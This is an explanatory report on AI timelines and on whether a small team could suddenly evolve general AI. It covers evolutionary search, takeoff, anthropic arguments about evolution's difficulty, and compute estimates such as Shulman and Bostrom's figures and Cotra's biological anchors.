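# AI timelines and the risk that one lab or one person suddenly evolves general AI

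## The scenario and its terms

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability. Most forecasters ask about general AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at virtually all cognitive work, from proving theorems to running a company. It is also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), human-level AI and true AI, though writers do not always mean quite the same thing by these names. Some prefer a loose definition. Jeff Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, a paper on algorithms that might generate general AI, says only that it is, roughly, AI as smart as humans or smarter, and he stays out of the debate over whether general intelligence exists.

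Many forecasters assume that a large company will build general AI first, by training ever larger neural networks in ever larger data centres. A less common forecast is that a small team, or even one person, will evolve it instead of designing it. On this view, a few people with enough computing power could produce general AI within years and pull far ahead before others could react.

In one possible version of the scenario, three researchers rent time in a data centre and write a program that evolves neural networks. It places each of ten thousand small networks in a simulated world full of puzzles and rivals, scores how well it does, and fills the next round with altered copies of the best. For months the networks learn little beyond finding food and opening doors. Then one night a few of them develop a way of learning that works for puzzles of any kind. Their descendants take over the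 population, and in the morning the researchers find a system that can learn whatever a person can learn. They set it to work on its own design. Within weeks it does AI research better than they do, and the large laboratories hear of it too late to catch up.

Clune describes almost the same scenario. He writes that the science-fiction story of a scientist who starts an experiment, goes to sleep and wakes to find that he has created sentient life is far more conceivable with the methods he proposes than with ordinary engineering. Someone might happen to combine the right ingredients, using an amount of computation that had produced little of interest for years, and learn of the result only afterwards. Clune thought this unlikely to happen soon and expected signs of much progress beforehand, but he did not rule out a large, unexpected step.

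The story runs four questions together:

1. Can this kind of search find general intelligence at all?
2. Can a small team afford it?
3. Would the last stretch be sudden, and confined to one developer?
4. How far do confident dates deserve trust?

A "yes" to one of these questions does not imply a "yes" to the next. Biological evolution produced human minds, so some search of this general kind works. But it took what Clune calls "unfathomable amounts of computation", and a method that needs that much is of no use to three people with a rented cluster. A method that needs far less might improve by small steps that everyone can see and copy, in which case nobody would be surprised. Or the jump might be sudden but happen in several places within a month, because the teams had read the same papers and bought the same chips. Being sure that a sudden jump will come one day also gives no indication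 of the year.

The odds shrink accordingly. Take someone who gives even odds that the search can work, even odds that a small team could then afford it, even odds that the end would then be sudden, and even odds that it would then stay with one developer. That person should give the whole story one chance in sixteen, before any question of dates. (The even odds only serve to show the arithmetic.)

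### How an evolutionary algorithm works

An evolutionary algorithm is a search that keeps a population of candidates, alters them, scores them and uses the best to produce the next round. A candidate can be anything a computer can store and test, such as the shape of an antenna, the wiring of a neural network or the text of a program.

The program begins by filling the population, usually at random. A test called the fitness function then gives every candidate a score. In selection, the program picks parents from the population. Candidates with high scores are more likely to be picked, and nobody has to understand why they scored well. The program makes children from the parents by recombination, which joins part of one parent to part of another, and by mutation, which changes a copy in small random ways. Recombination can save a great deal of time, because a single child can combine the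 good front half of one parent with the good back half of another. The children replace some or all of the old population, and the program returns to the test.

A toy problem shows what the method can and cannot do. Each candidate is a string of 20 binary digits, and the target is 20 ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, the population has one member and there is no recombination. In each trial, the program copies the string, flips each digit of the copy with probability 1/20, and keeps the copy if it scores at least as well as the original.

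Suppose the score is the number of ones. A random string starts with about ten wrong digits. When *k* digits are wrong, the chance that a trial corrects exactly one of them and leaves the other nineteen digits unchanged is *k* × (1/20) × (19/20)^19, or about *k*/53. The next improvement therefore takes at most about 53/*k* trials on average, which is about five when ten digits are wrong and 53 when one is. Adding up these waits, from ten wrong digits down to one, gives about 155 trials.

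If only the fitness function changes, so that the complete string scores one point and every other string scores zero, a string with nineteen correct digits scores the same as a string with none. Since all the copies tie, the program keeps whichever comes along, and the search drifts among the 2^20 (1,048,576) possible strings. It needs on the order of a million trials, no better than blind guessing. With 40 digits, the search needs a little under 400 trials with the graded score and about a trillion with the all-or-nothing one.

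A score can also mislead the search. If the program counts zeros instead, but gives the top mark to the complete string of ones, the search quickly reaches twenty zeros and gets stuck, because almost every change lowers the score. It can escape only by flipping all twenty digits in one trial, which has a chance of about one in 10^26. Clune calls this problem deception and considers it worse than a missing signal.

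So success depends on whether partial progress earns a reward, and a faster computer helps little without such rewards. A computer a thousand times faster adds only ten binary digits to the length of string that blind guessing can find, since 2^10 is about a thousand.

It is hard to say what the graded score would be for general intelligence. Clune borrows an example from the researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, in which someone tries to breed human-level intelligence out of bacteria by selecting those that do best on IQ tests. Every candidate fails until the population contains something about as clever as a human child, so until then the scores give no basis for selection. This is the same problem as the all-or-nothing string, but with a far longer string. Clune adds that there is no agreed definition of intelligence from which to build the test, and that the steps toward a great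 invention seldom resemble the invention. Someone who wanted a microwave oven and rewarded engineers for heating food faster would never have funded the radar research that led to it.

To get around this, Clune proposes an algorithm that learns three things by itself, instead of scoring for intelligence directly: the neural network's structure, its learning rule, and the worlds in which it practises. The algorithm would favour worlds that are neither too easy nor too hard and in which skills learned elsewhere are useful, so that each world gives partial credit towards the next. Clune admits that he does not know how to score such worlds, and he calls this part the hardest and least understood of the three.

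The hope of evolving general AI rests on open-endedness, the property of a process that keeps producing new and more complex things without a fixed goal, as life on Earth has done. An open-ended process does not have to produce general AI. Clune gives the counterexample of an algorithm that produces new kinds of music forever. A search for general AI also does not have to be open-ended, since it could stop once a candidate passed a final test.

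Clune also objects when people call his proposal an evolutionary approach. He says evolution is one option for the outer loop of the search, but a researcher could instead use gradient methods, which calculate the small changes to a network's numbers that would raise its score. His objection was partly tactical, because many colleagues had dismissed evolutionary methods and he did not want them to dismiss his idea too. The objection is fair, and it means the first of the four questions covers more than random mutation. Even if random mutation failed, another kind of automatic search might succeed. One important variant is LLM-guided evolution, in which a large language model (a neural network trained on huge amounts of text) writes the altered candidates in place of random change. In the toy problem, this would be like having a helper who can often guess which digits are wrong. The helper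 saves many trials, but the search still needs a score that shows when a candidate has improved.

### Takeoff, breakout and self-improvement

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts anywhere from days to a couple of years. In this report, breakout means that one developer pulls far ahead of all others in AI capability, though elsewhere the word can mean software escaping from a computer. A fast takeoff could happen without a breakout if, for example, three laboratories went through it side by side. A developer could also break out slowly, if its lead kept growing for a decade. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in 2008 and 2011 whether a fast takeoff would put one group ahead of the whole world.

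The three researchers in the story have two sudden strokes of luck. The first comes overnight, when their networks go from opening doors to learning anything. This is a discontinuity, a jump worth many years of progress at the earlier rate, and it happens below human level. The second is the fast takeoff of the following weeks, which depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the AI that does the improving, so that each gain helps produce the next. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm improves its candidates, but the code that mutates and selects them stays the same. An evolutionary search could therefore produce a general AI that is slow to improve itself, and people could build a self-improving system by conventional engineering, without evolution. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) traces the goal of self-improving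 software to the beginnings of computer science and examines the limits that computation places on it.

Estimating what a small team can compute requires a unit. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Total computation is measured in FLOP and speed in FLOP/s, which older papers write as FLOPS. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. A slower machine can reach the same total given more days, so a team that is short of hardware can partly compensate by running it for longer. This has limits because the gaps in this subject are often several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A search that takes a week on one machine would take about 19,000 years on a machine a million times slower.

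### Where the idea comes from

The idea of an "intelligence explosion" comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one and that an "explosion" would follow. He gave the idea its lasting form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In a passage that Vernor Vinge quoted in *Technological Singularity* (1993), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century and that it would be the last invention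 people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Good's argument leaves open how long each round of design takes. If every improvement is harder to find than the one before, better machines may produce their successors no faster than people did. Good also expected the first machine to be designed rather than evolved. He thought its designers would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought, and he guessed they would build it from vast artificial neural circuitry.

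From the 1970s, the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that if evolution had produced intelligence without any goal, engineers deliberately trying to build it should be able to succeed too, much as birds had shown that flight was possible before anyone built an aeroplane.

The idea of a small team building general AI appeared around 2000. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed reaching smarter-than-human intelligence through a "seed AI", a program that would enhance itself until it could decide what to do next. The *Seed AI* entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, describes the seed as a program of minimal intelligence that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human help. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) recalls that people in those circles a decade or two ago commonly pictured a small team building a system that would go from unimpressive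 to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. The slogan for this scenario was "brain in a box in a basement".

Clune's paper connected the idea of evolving AI with the idea of a small team building it. He argues that engineers who assemble intelligence piece by piece may one day need something like the Apollo programme, in which a very large group works for years to fit dozens or hundreds of parts together. An algorithm that learns the parts for itself doesn't need such a large group, so small teams can start now. But on his account they may not be able to finish, because the method will need extraordinary amounts of computation by the standards of 2019. He thought the learning method was somewhat more likely than the engineers' route to reach general AI first, but he was very unsure.

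Investors have since backed the idea on a scale few academic proposals receive. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune now treats AI-generating algorithms and self-improving AI as the same thing. He has co-founded a company to build it, Recursive Superintelligence. The company had fewer than 30 staff when it announced more than $650 million of funding in May 2026, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026). That is a small team, but it has far more money than a person working alone is likely to have.

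## What human evolution shows about the difficulty of building intelligence

Natural selection, which works without foresight, is the only precedent for an automatic search that produces general intelligence. It is harder than it looks to judge how much this precedent should encourage engineers attempting such a search.

Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, argued from animals as much as from people. Intelligence had arisen separately in vertebrates and in molluscs, whose common ancestor was something like a hydra with a simple net of nerves. He described a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a corked fishbowl, wraps three arms round the bowl and pulls out the cork with another. He also cited elephants that stuffed mud into the bells they wore so that they could steal bananas at night. Moravec concluded that designing the equal of anything that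 evolved is "not an impossibly difficult task". He also believed that a device too difficult for human technology should not turn up in nature, which is plainly too strong, since no engineer in 1976 could build a living cell.

Hans Moravec blamed the slow progress of AI on slow computers, which he thought fell short of the human nervous system by a factor of up to a million. He wrote that with enough power, even a shingle will fly. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note in the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, casts doubt on this, suggesting that the ideas of the time might not have been good enough even with a billion times the computing power. Evolution also had to find the ideas, and the argument depends on how hard they were to find.

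Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do it, people can probably do it before long, since they can think ahead. He specified that evolution did this mechanically and without miracles, because a critic might answer that it had supernatural help, a history too complicated to repeat, or enormous luck. Anyone who believes in extraordinary luck therefore has to reject the first premise. Chalmers found that premise plausible, but people are badly placed to judge how lucky evolution was.

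### Two arguments in one

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom took the reasoning apart and found two arguments in it. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, call one of them the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution to produce.
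3. If human intelligence is non-hard for evolution, then building its equal is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If the task is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably manage it before too long.
5. So engineers will produce human-level AI before too long.

Premise 3 compares human designers with evolution. In the talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman notes that evolution has huge populations and many generations but explores only small changes to what already exists. People have less time and fewer resources, but they have theories and can plan. They achieved supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which evolution never did. If people search better than evolution, then producing anything evolution produced is no harder for them than it was for evolution. But we cannot tell from evolutionary history how much better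 people are at searching for intelligence in particular. Shulman and Bostrom observe that someone optimistic enough about AI researchers would not need the evolutionary argument.

The other argument, from evolutionary algorithms, keeps premises 1 and 2 but replaces 3 and 4 with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, within a human timescale, all the selection that led to human intelligence. People could then get human-level AI by running an evolutionary algorithm, even if they never understood the result. The three researchers with the rented data centre need this argument. Shulman and Bostrom doubted its hardware premise because, by their figures, directly re-running evolution would remain infeasible even after another century of steady gains in computing.

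### What every evolved observer sees

Both arguments need premise 2, which does not follow from premise 1. Shulman and Bostrom describe two possible situations. If intelligence is *non-hard*, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life evolve something as intelligent as humans. If intelligence is *hard*, workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and only one in 10^1000 planets with life evolves human-level intelligence.

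These correspond to the graded and the all-or-nothing score in the problem of the twenty binary digits. Suppose that only searches that reach twenty ones are reported. Every report then describes a success, whichever score the program used, and someone who reads only these reports cannot tell an easy search from a nearly hopeless one. People are in the same position, because however rare intelligence is, everyone who evolved to wonder about it lives on a planet where it arose. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

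Scientists could exist on a planet where sonar never evolved, so finding sonar on Earth is evidence about how often it evolves. If sonar evolves on 1 per cent of inhabited planets under one theory and on all of them under another, finding it on Earth multiplies the odds in favour of the second theory by 100. Finding intelligence on Earth does not, by itself, give the same support to a theory that makes intelligence common, because any planet with scientists must have intelligence.

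If intelligence is very hard to evolve, even a perfect re-run of Earth's history would almost certainly produce no intelligent life. Someone trying to evolve AI would then have to simulate many planets.

### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this effect. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two leading rules with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin, then creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. One of these people knows the set-up and learns that her room number is between 1 and 10. What probability should she assign to heads?

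Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), she should reason as if she had been picked at random from all the observers of her kind. Before she sees her number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everyone has a number from 1 to 10, and if it landed tails, only one person in a hundred does. Once she sees that her number is in this range, heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails, which gives it a probability of 100/101.

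Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), her existence is also evidence that many people exist. Before she sees her number, she should consider tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Her low number then favours heads by 100 to 1, so the two factors cancel and she is left with even odds.

SSA and SIA give very different results when applied to evolution. Under SSA, if observers of our kind are evolved intelligent beings, human existence is no evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve, because all such observers will find that they evolved either way. Under SIA, human existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence is not hard to evolve, because there would then be 10^1000 times as many planets with people like us. Even if all the other evidence favoured hard intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, a follower of SIA should bet ten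 billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard. But SIA does not favour intelligence evolving as easily as possible, because if it arose quickly and everywhere, few observers would find themselves, as people do, on an old planet with no sign of aliens.

Under SIA, anyone who gives any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it exists. A rule that settles the size of the universe without observation seems a poor basis for a forecast about computers. SIA's defenders accept such results and can rely on premise 2. Anyone who rejects SIA has to look at the history of life in more detail to assess that premise.

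### Crows, octopuses and elephants

Observers will find that intelligence evolved in their own line of descent, because otherwise they would not exist to observe it. This selection effect does not guarantee clever animals on other branches, so under the self-sampling assumption (SSA) those animals are evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve.

Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. The crow and human lines split about 300 million years ago, and Shulman and Bostrom cite a crow named Betty who, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which split off about 100 million years ago, recognise themselves in mirrors. If some step between the first nervous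 systems and this level of intelligence were extremely improbable, it would be unlikely to have happened several times on one planet.

This evidence has limits. An octopus may solve problems with machinery that could never be developed into a human mind, much as a chess program can beat a grandmaster and be useless at everything else. The clever animals also share any lucky evolutionary steps that occurred before their lineages split. Nervous systems evolved only once, and the wormlike ancestor may have had some inconspicuous feature that later made large brains possible. Similarly, eyes developed in many lineages, but all of them use the same family of light-sensitive proteins, which the common ancestor already had.

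No other living animal has reached human-level intelligence, but this is only weak evidence that the last stretch of evolution toward it was the hard part. Humans have driven many species to extinction and are firmly established as the dominant tool-user. The first technological species on any planet would probably be alone, even if others could easily have followed.

Shulman concludes that the evidence from animals leaves three possibilities open. Evolving from worm to human may be fairly easy throughout. The worm may, by unusual luck, have had a brain plan that extended well. Or there may be a hard step between crows or chimpanzees and humans. The worm's luck would matter a great deal to someone who starts from random networks and relies on selection to find a good brain plan, but little to an engineer who can dissect brains and copy the plan. A hard last step could be a problem for both.

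### The timing of the steps

Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the expanding Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in a little over a billion years. People therefore appeared about four-fifths of the way through the time available. The physicist Brandon Carter thought this counted against the view that intelligence evolves easily. If intelligence typically took much less time to evolve than a planet has, people should have appeared much earlier. If it typically takes far longer, it evolves on only a few planets, and it must still do so before time runs out, so the inhabitants of those planets would also find that they had appeared late. There is no reason in advance to expect the typical time to match the lifetime of a planet, so Carter considered the longer times more likely. On this reasoning, premise 2 is probably false.

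The same dates also limit the number of lucky steps. A step is hard if its expected waiting time is longer than the whole habitable period. Robin Hanson compares hard steps to locks that someone must pick by trial and error, all within an hour, and we hear only about the successes. A lock that takes ten hours on average and one that takes a million years both have a small, nearly constant chance of opening in any given minute, though the second lock's chance is far smaller. If both open within the hour, their opening times have almost the same distribution, so we can infer almost nothing about how hard each step was from when it happened.

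The timing of human evolution gives some evidence of how many hard steps there were. In the simplest version of the model, the steps come in a fixed order, and the chance that all *n* hard steps finish in the first four-fifths of the available time is (4/5)^*n*. For seven steps that is 21 per cent, the figure Hanson obtained. It falls to about 1 per cent for twenty steps and to about two in ten billion for a hundred, so a history with hundreds of hard steps is very hard to believe. The model also allows at most one hard step in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines parted, a period of about a thousandth of the total. Shulman adds that, if few hard steps came late in the line leading to humans, AI at the level of a mouse or a chimpanzee might give little warning before AI at the human level.

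But a single step with odds of one in 10^1000 fits the dates. The model also leaves out dead ends, in which a poor design for a nervous system arises early, fills the available niches and blocks a better one. Under SSA, Shulman and Bostrom find that the evidence is consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve, but not with many of the particular ways it could be hard. They take this as moderate support for premise 2, which seems fair as long as "moderate" is not read as "nearly certain."

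### Engineers may skip the search

Even if intelligence evolved easily, engineers do not have to build it the way evolution did. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, describes natural selection as an outer algorithm that searched for an inner one, the brain. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, far too little to store what an adult knows, so evolution must mainly have produced a way of learning. Engineers could write a learning algorithm themselves. In Byrnes's preferred analogy, the genome corresponds to the program code, a human lifetime to training, and natural selection to the programmers' work.

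Byrnes argues against a specific scenario in which an automatic search does most of the design and produces a general AI that no longer needs the search, and the search's owners have no idea how the AI works. This happens overnight to the three researchers.

Byrnes thinks precedent is against using automatic search to find learning algorithms. People who wanted machines with flapping wings studied wings and aerodynamics rather than breeding generations of machines. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* includes an imaginary sceptic who insists that they would have had to breed them, crashing each generation to improve the next. Byrnes also argues that automatic search suits things that are complicated but need little computing power to run, such as a program that recognises trucks in photographs. He considers learning algorithms a poor fit because they rest on a few general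 principles and need a great deal of computing power to run.

Each candidate has to learn for a long time before anyone can score it. Byrnes guesses that an early general AI would need weeks or months. If the three researchers take a month to test their ten thousand networks and keep only the best one, each round gives them about 13 bits of information, enough to settle 13 yes-or-no questions about the design. In a year they would settle about 160. They could get more out of each round by keeping many parents and recombining them. Byrnes thinks a search this slow can tune the settings of a human design but cannot invent a new one. He adds that an algorithm that emerged inside a neural network would run far more slowly than one programmers had written to suit their chips.

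Commenters on the post disputed several of these points. One cited a 2021 experiment by Co-Reyes and colleagues, in which an evolutionary search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard way of learning from rewards. Byrnes replied that the search had supplied a single formula, containing at most 104 bits of information, for a program that people had otherwise written, and that the experimenters had made sure the known method was among the options.

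GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, fits Byrnes's argument less well. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, though nobody had programmed that ability. Gradient descent, an automatic search, had produced a learner of sorts. Byrnes did not think it was the right sort, because the model could not keep building up knowledge without further training. A commenter expected later models to learn competently from longer and longer texts, and they have. Another objection was that the loss of speed would be less than tenfold. One commenter thought the weak progress of searches for learning algorithms was a reason to raise an estimate of the computation needed from perhaps 10^28 operations to 10^33, but not to rule the method out.

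Byrnes expects automatic search to play some part in building general AI, and he allowed that a few more such searches might be enough, though he doubted it. The remaining dispute is over how much of the design the search would have to do. His objection also doesn't rule out a small team succeeding, since three people might come up with the right idea without such a search, and he has separate reasons for expecting a sudden jump.

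### From possibility to dates

If the brain is a mechanism, evolution shows that a process with no understanding can build a general intelligence out of ordinary matter. This is a strong argument against the view that building one is impossible in principle, but it doesn't establish when people will do it, and its supporters have disagreed widely about the date. In the 1970s, Moravec hoped for machines equal to people within about a decade. Chalmers, who made much the same argument, took "before long" to mean within centuries. He said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. They disagreed less about evolution than about the main obstacle, which Moravec thought was slow hardware and Chalmers thought was finding the right algorithms.

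The evolution of human intelligence is even weaker evidence that a small team could build general AI. "Engineers" in Shulman and Bostrom's premises could mean three people or the entire computer industry, and the evolutionary search that produced human minds ran across a whole planet of animals. Much of that search went into things an AI does not need, such as immune systems and the chemistry of cells. But three people with a rented cluster would have to skip nearly all of it, and the history of life does not show how much they could skip and still succeed.

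## How much computing power evolving intelligence would take

A team that wants to evolve general AI must either use as much computation as natural evolution did or find a way to skip most of it. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the full amount in 2012. Their estimate appears to be off by a factor of a thousand, but with or without that error, the amount is far more than anyone can buy.

### Counting neurons

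In an evolutionary algorithm, the fitness function usually takes most of the computation. A test of intelligence has to let each candidate's brain develop, learn and think, so Shulman and Bostrom estimated how many neurons a computer would have to simulate. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, they would have 10^24 in total. This estimate is deliberately high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons. Shulman and Bostrom then multiplied by ten to cover birds, reptiles, mammals and tiny sea creatures, which gives 10^25. Humans add very little to this because before farming there were fewer than ten million people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

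They then imagined a computer that gets through a billion years of evolution, longer than nervous systems have existed, in a single year. It has to run a billion times faster than nature, so its speed must be:

10^25 neurons × 10^9 × the FLOP/s needed to simulate one neuron in real time

The last factor is the least certain, because nobody knows how much of a neuron's detail matters for intelligence. The figures below follow from Shulman and Bostrom's inputs, rounded to the nearest power of ten before being converted to a year's total.

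| How the computer models a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed (FLOP/s) | Total for the year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract models of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple single neurons | 10^3 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Realistic electrical behaviour (the Hodgkin-Huxley model) | 10^6 | 10^40 | 3 × 10^47 |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 3 × 10^50 to 3 × 10^51 |

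Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end should be 10^34. To get 10^31, simulating a neuron would have to take only a thousandth of an operation per second. Perhaps they subtracted the same three orders of magnitude twice.

Their remarks on hardware also fit the higher figure better. They wrote that ordinary computers were improving tenfold every 6.7 years, and that a century of this would not be enough to close the gap, starting from the day's fastest supercomputer at 10^16 FLOP/s. A century at that rate adds 15 orders of magnitude, which would just about reach 10^31 but fall short of 10^34 by a factor of a thousand.

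### The distance from the largest training runs

The largest known training run is that of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing used in AI, puts it at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Companies do not always publish such figures, so somebody may have done a larger run. But even a run a hundred times larger would close only two orders of magnitude of a gap that is 15 to 25 orders wide. (With the misprinted low end, the gap would start at 12.)

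Epoch AI also estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, the largest training run would match a re-run of evolution in 21 to 35 years, or 17 at the misprinted low end. Shulman and Bostrom thought even a century of progress would not be enough. The estimates differ because they expected extra hardware and longer runs to add only a few orders of magnitude in all, while the fivefold trend assumes that AI companies keep buying more chips and running them for longer. If growth came only from better computers, improving at the 2012 rate, the smaller gap would take about a century to close.

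The other sources of growth may run out much sooner. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, and expects that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Companies could use more chips at once, but that is also getting harder. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that a much larger run would tie up most developers' chips for months and force them to spread the work over several data centres, which is less efficient. Developers had also found cheaper ways to improve their models, such as training them to reason after the main run.

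The largest data centres are also growing less than fivefold a year. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected the monthly capacity of the largest sites to rise from just over 20 training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, to more than 225 by the end of 2027. That is an elevenfold rise in about two years, or 3.3 to 3.4 times a year. At that rate, closing the gap would take roughly 28 to 48 years, and nobody has shown that such growth could last for decades.

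All the AI chips in the world would be far too slow to re-run evolution. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, by the end of 2025. An H100 can do up to 1,979 trillion low-precision operations a second, so all of these chips running at full speed for a year would perform about 1.3 × 10^30 operations. Even the least demanding re-run of evolution would take them more than 200 billion years.

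### Counting DNA

Estimates based on DNA are even larger. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, concluded that nobody evolves substantial programs from scratch because doing so takes far too much computation. He supported this with estimates of how much computing the living world does.

One estimate treats the copying of genes into RNA as a kind of computation. All the cells on Earth hold about 5.3 × 10^37 base pairs of DNA, the "letters" of the genetic code. If cells copied all of it into RNA at 30 letters a second, they would perform about 10^39 operations a second, 10^22 times as many as Tianhe-2, once the world's fastest supercomputer.

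Another estimate, which Yampolskiy takes from Mahoney, covers the whole history of life. It assumes that 10^31 cells, each with a million base pairs, have copied themselves every 10^6 seconds (about 12 days) for three billion years. That takes 10^48 copying operations, or about 10^50 operations if making RNA and proteins is included. Mahoney put the world's computing power at about 10^20 operations a second. At that rate, 10^50 operations would take about 3 × 10^22 years.

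Evolution takes so much computing power because of the number of creatures in each generation and the work of testing them, not because of the number of generations. Yampolskiy quotes an estimate of 10^12 generations since life began, and a mobile phone performs more steps than that in an hour. For software, the test is also hard to write. Yampolskiy asks how anyone could score an operating system without human users, who would slow every generation to a human pace. He writes that, on some assumptions, enough computing power may never exist.

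His DNA figures are a poor guide to how much computing power evolving intelligence would take, because most of the operations he counts are bacteria copying themselves. His figures for neurons aren't an independent check either, because he quotes them from Shulman and Bostrom, including the apparent misprint.

### How much of evolution a programmer could skip

Natural selection was not directed at intelligence, so a programmer trying to evolve it could avoid a great deal of waste. Larger brains use more energy and often take longer to mature, and in a dangerous place an animal may die before it benefits from what it has learned. Shulman and Bostrom add that evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, doesn't exploit the tendency of similar mutations to have similar effects, and can get stuck on designs that a person would see how to improve. A programmer could select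 for problem-solving alone and set gradually harder tests.

Testing a candidate could also take much less computing power than simulating every neuron of an animal from birth to death. A few puzzles in an abstract world might be enough to evaluate the candidate.

Skipping biochemistry does not, however, reduce Shulman and Bostrom's estimate any further, because they had already left it out by starting with nervous systems and counting only neurons. It reduces only estimates that start from the DNA figures.

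Shulman and Bostrom found no good basis for estimating the total saving, and wrote that "for aught we know" it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Nobody knows what fraction of natural selection improved intelligence, or how long a test must run to distinguish a promising brain from a poor one. Uncertainties like these multiply. If four separate savings each reduced the computing power needed by a factor of between ten and a million, together they would reduce it by between 4 and 24 orders of magnitude.

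If the neuron models that need the least compute are detailed enough, and the reduction in compute is 25 orders of magnitude, evolving human-level intelligence takes about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. That looks far too low, because a single modern AI chip can do it in under two minutes. Programmers have run evolutionary algorithms for far longer without producing human-level intelligence, so either the reduction is smaller or the starting amount of compute is higher.

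### Cotra's two anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, also used biology to estimate when developers could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This overlaps with general AI but is defined differently. She compared the computation needed for training with six quantities taken wholly or partly from biology, which she called anchors. Two of them are directly relevant to evolving intelligence.

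Her evolution anchor is the computation that all brains have done since the first neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out the calculation:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

The 10^4 FLOP/s is for a nematode, a tiny worm, which Cotra took as the average ancestor. Her result is within a factor of about three of the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, because both calculations assume that all the brains alive at one time perform about 10^25 FLOP/s. The estimates agree less well than this suggests, because Shulman and Bostrom reach that figure only with the model of a neuron that needs the least computation. Even a very simple model of single neurons makes their total a thousand times larger.

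The lifetime anchor is the computation one brain does while growing up. Cotra's central estimate for the brain is about 10^15 FLOP/s, and 32 years is about 10^9 seconds, so the raw figure is 10^24 FLOP. Her median for this anchor is much higher, about 10^28 according to Epoch AI's summary of her report. She raised it partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* reports that her factors for this range from about 10 to 1,000 across her anchors. She also raised it because low values would have meant that systems of a size already built had a good chance of being transformative, which they plainly were not. Later models make the raw figure look even less plausible as the total computation needed. Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train in 2022, more than the raw figure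 for a human upbringing, and it was not general AI.

The two anchors differ so much because a newborn child already has a brain plan that evolution found. The lifetime anchor is the computation needed to teach one good learner. A team that evolves its learner also has to find the plan, and may have to run something like an upbringing every time it tests a candidate. At the raw figure, a single generation of ten thousand brain-sized networks, each given one upbringing, would take 10^28 FLOP, twenty times the computation of the largest known training run.

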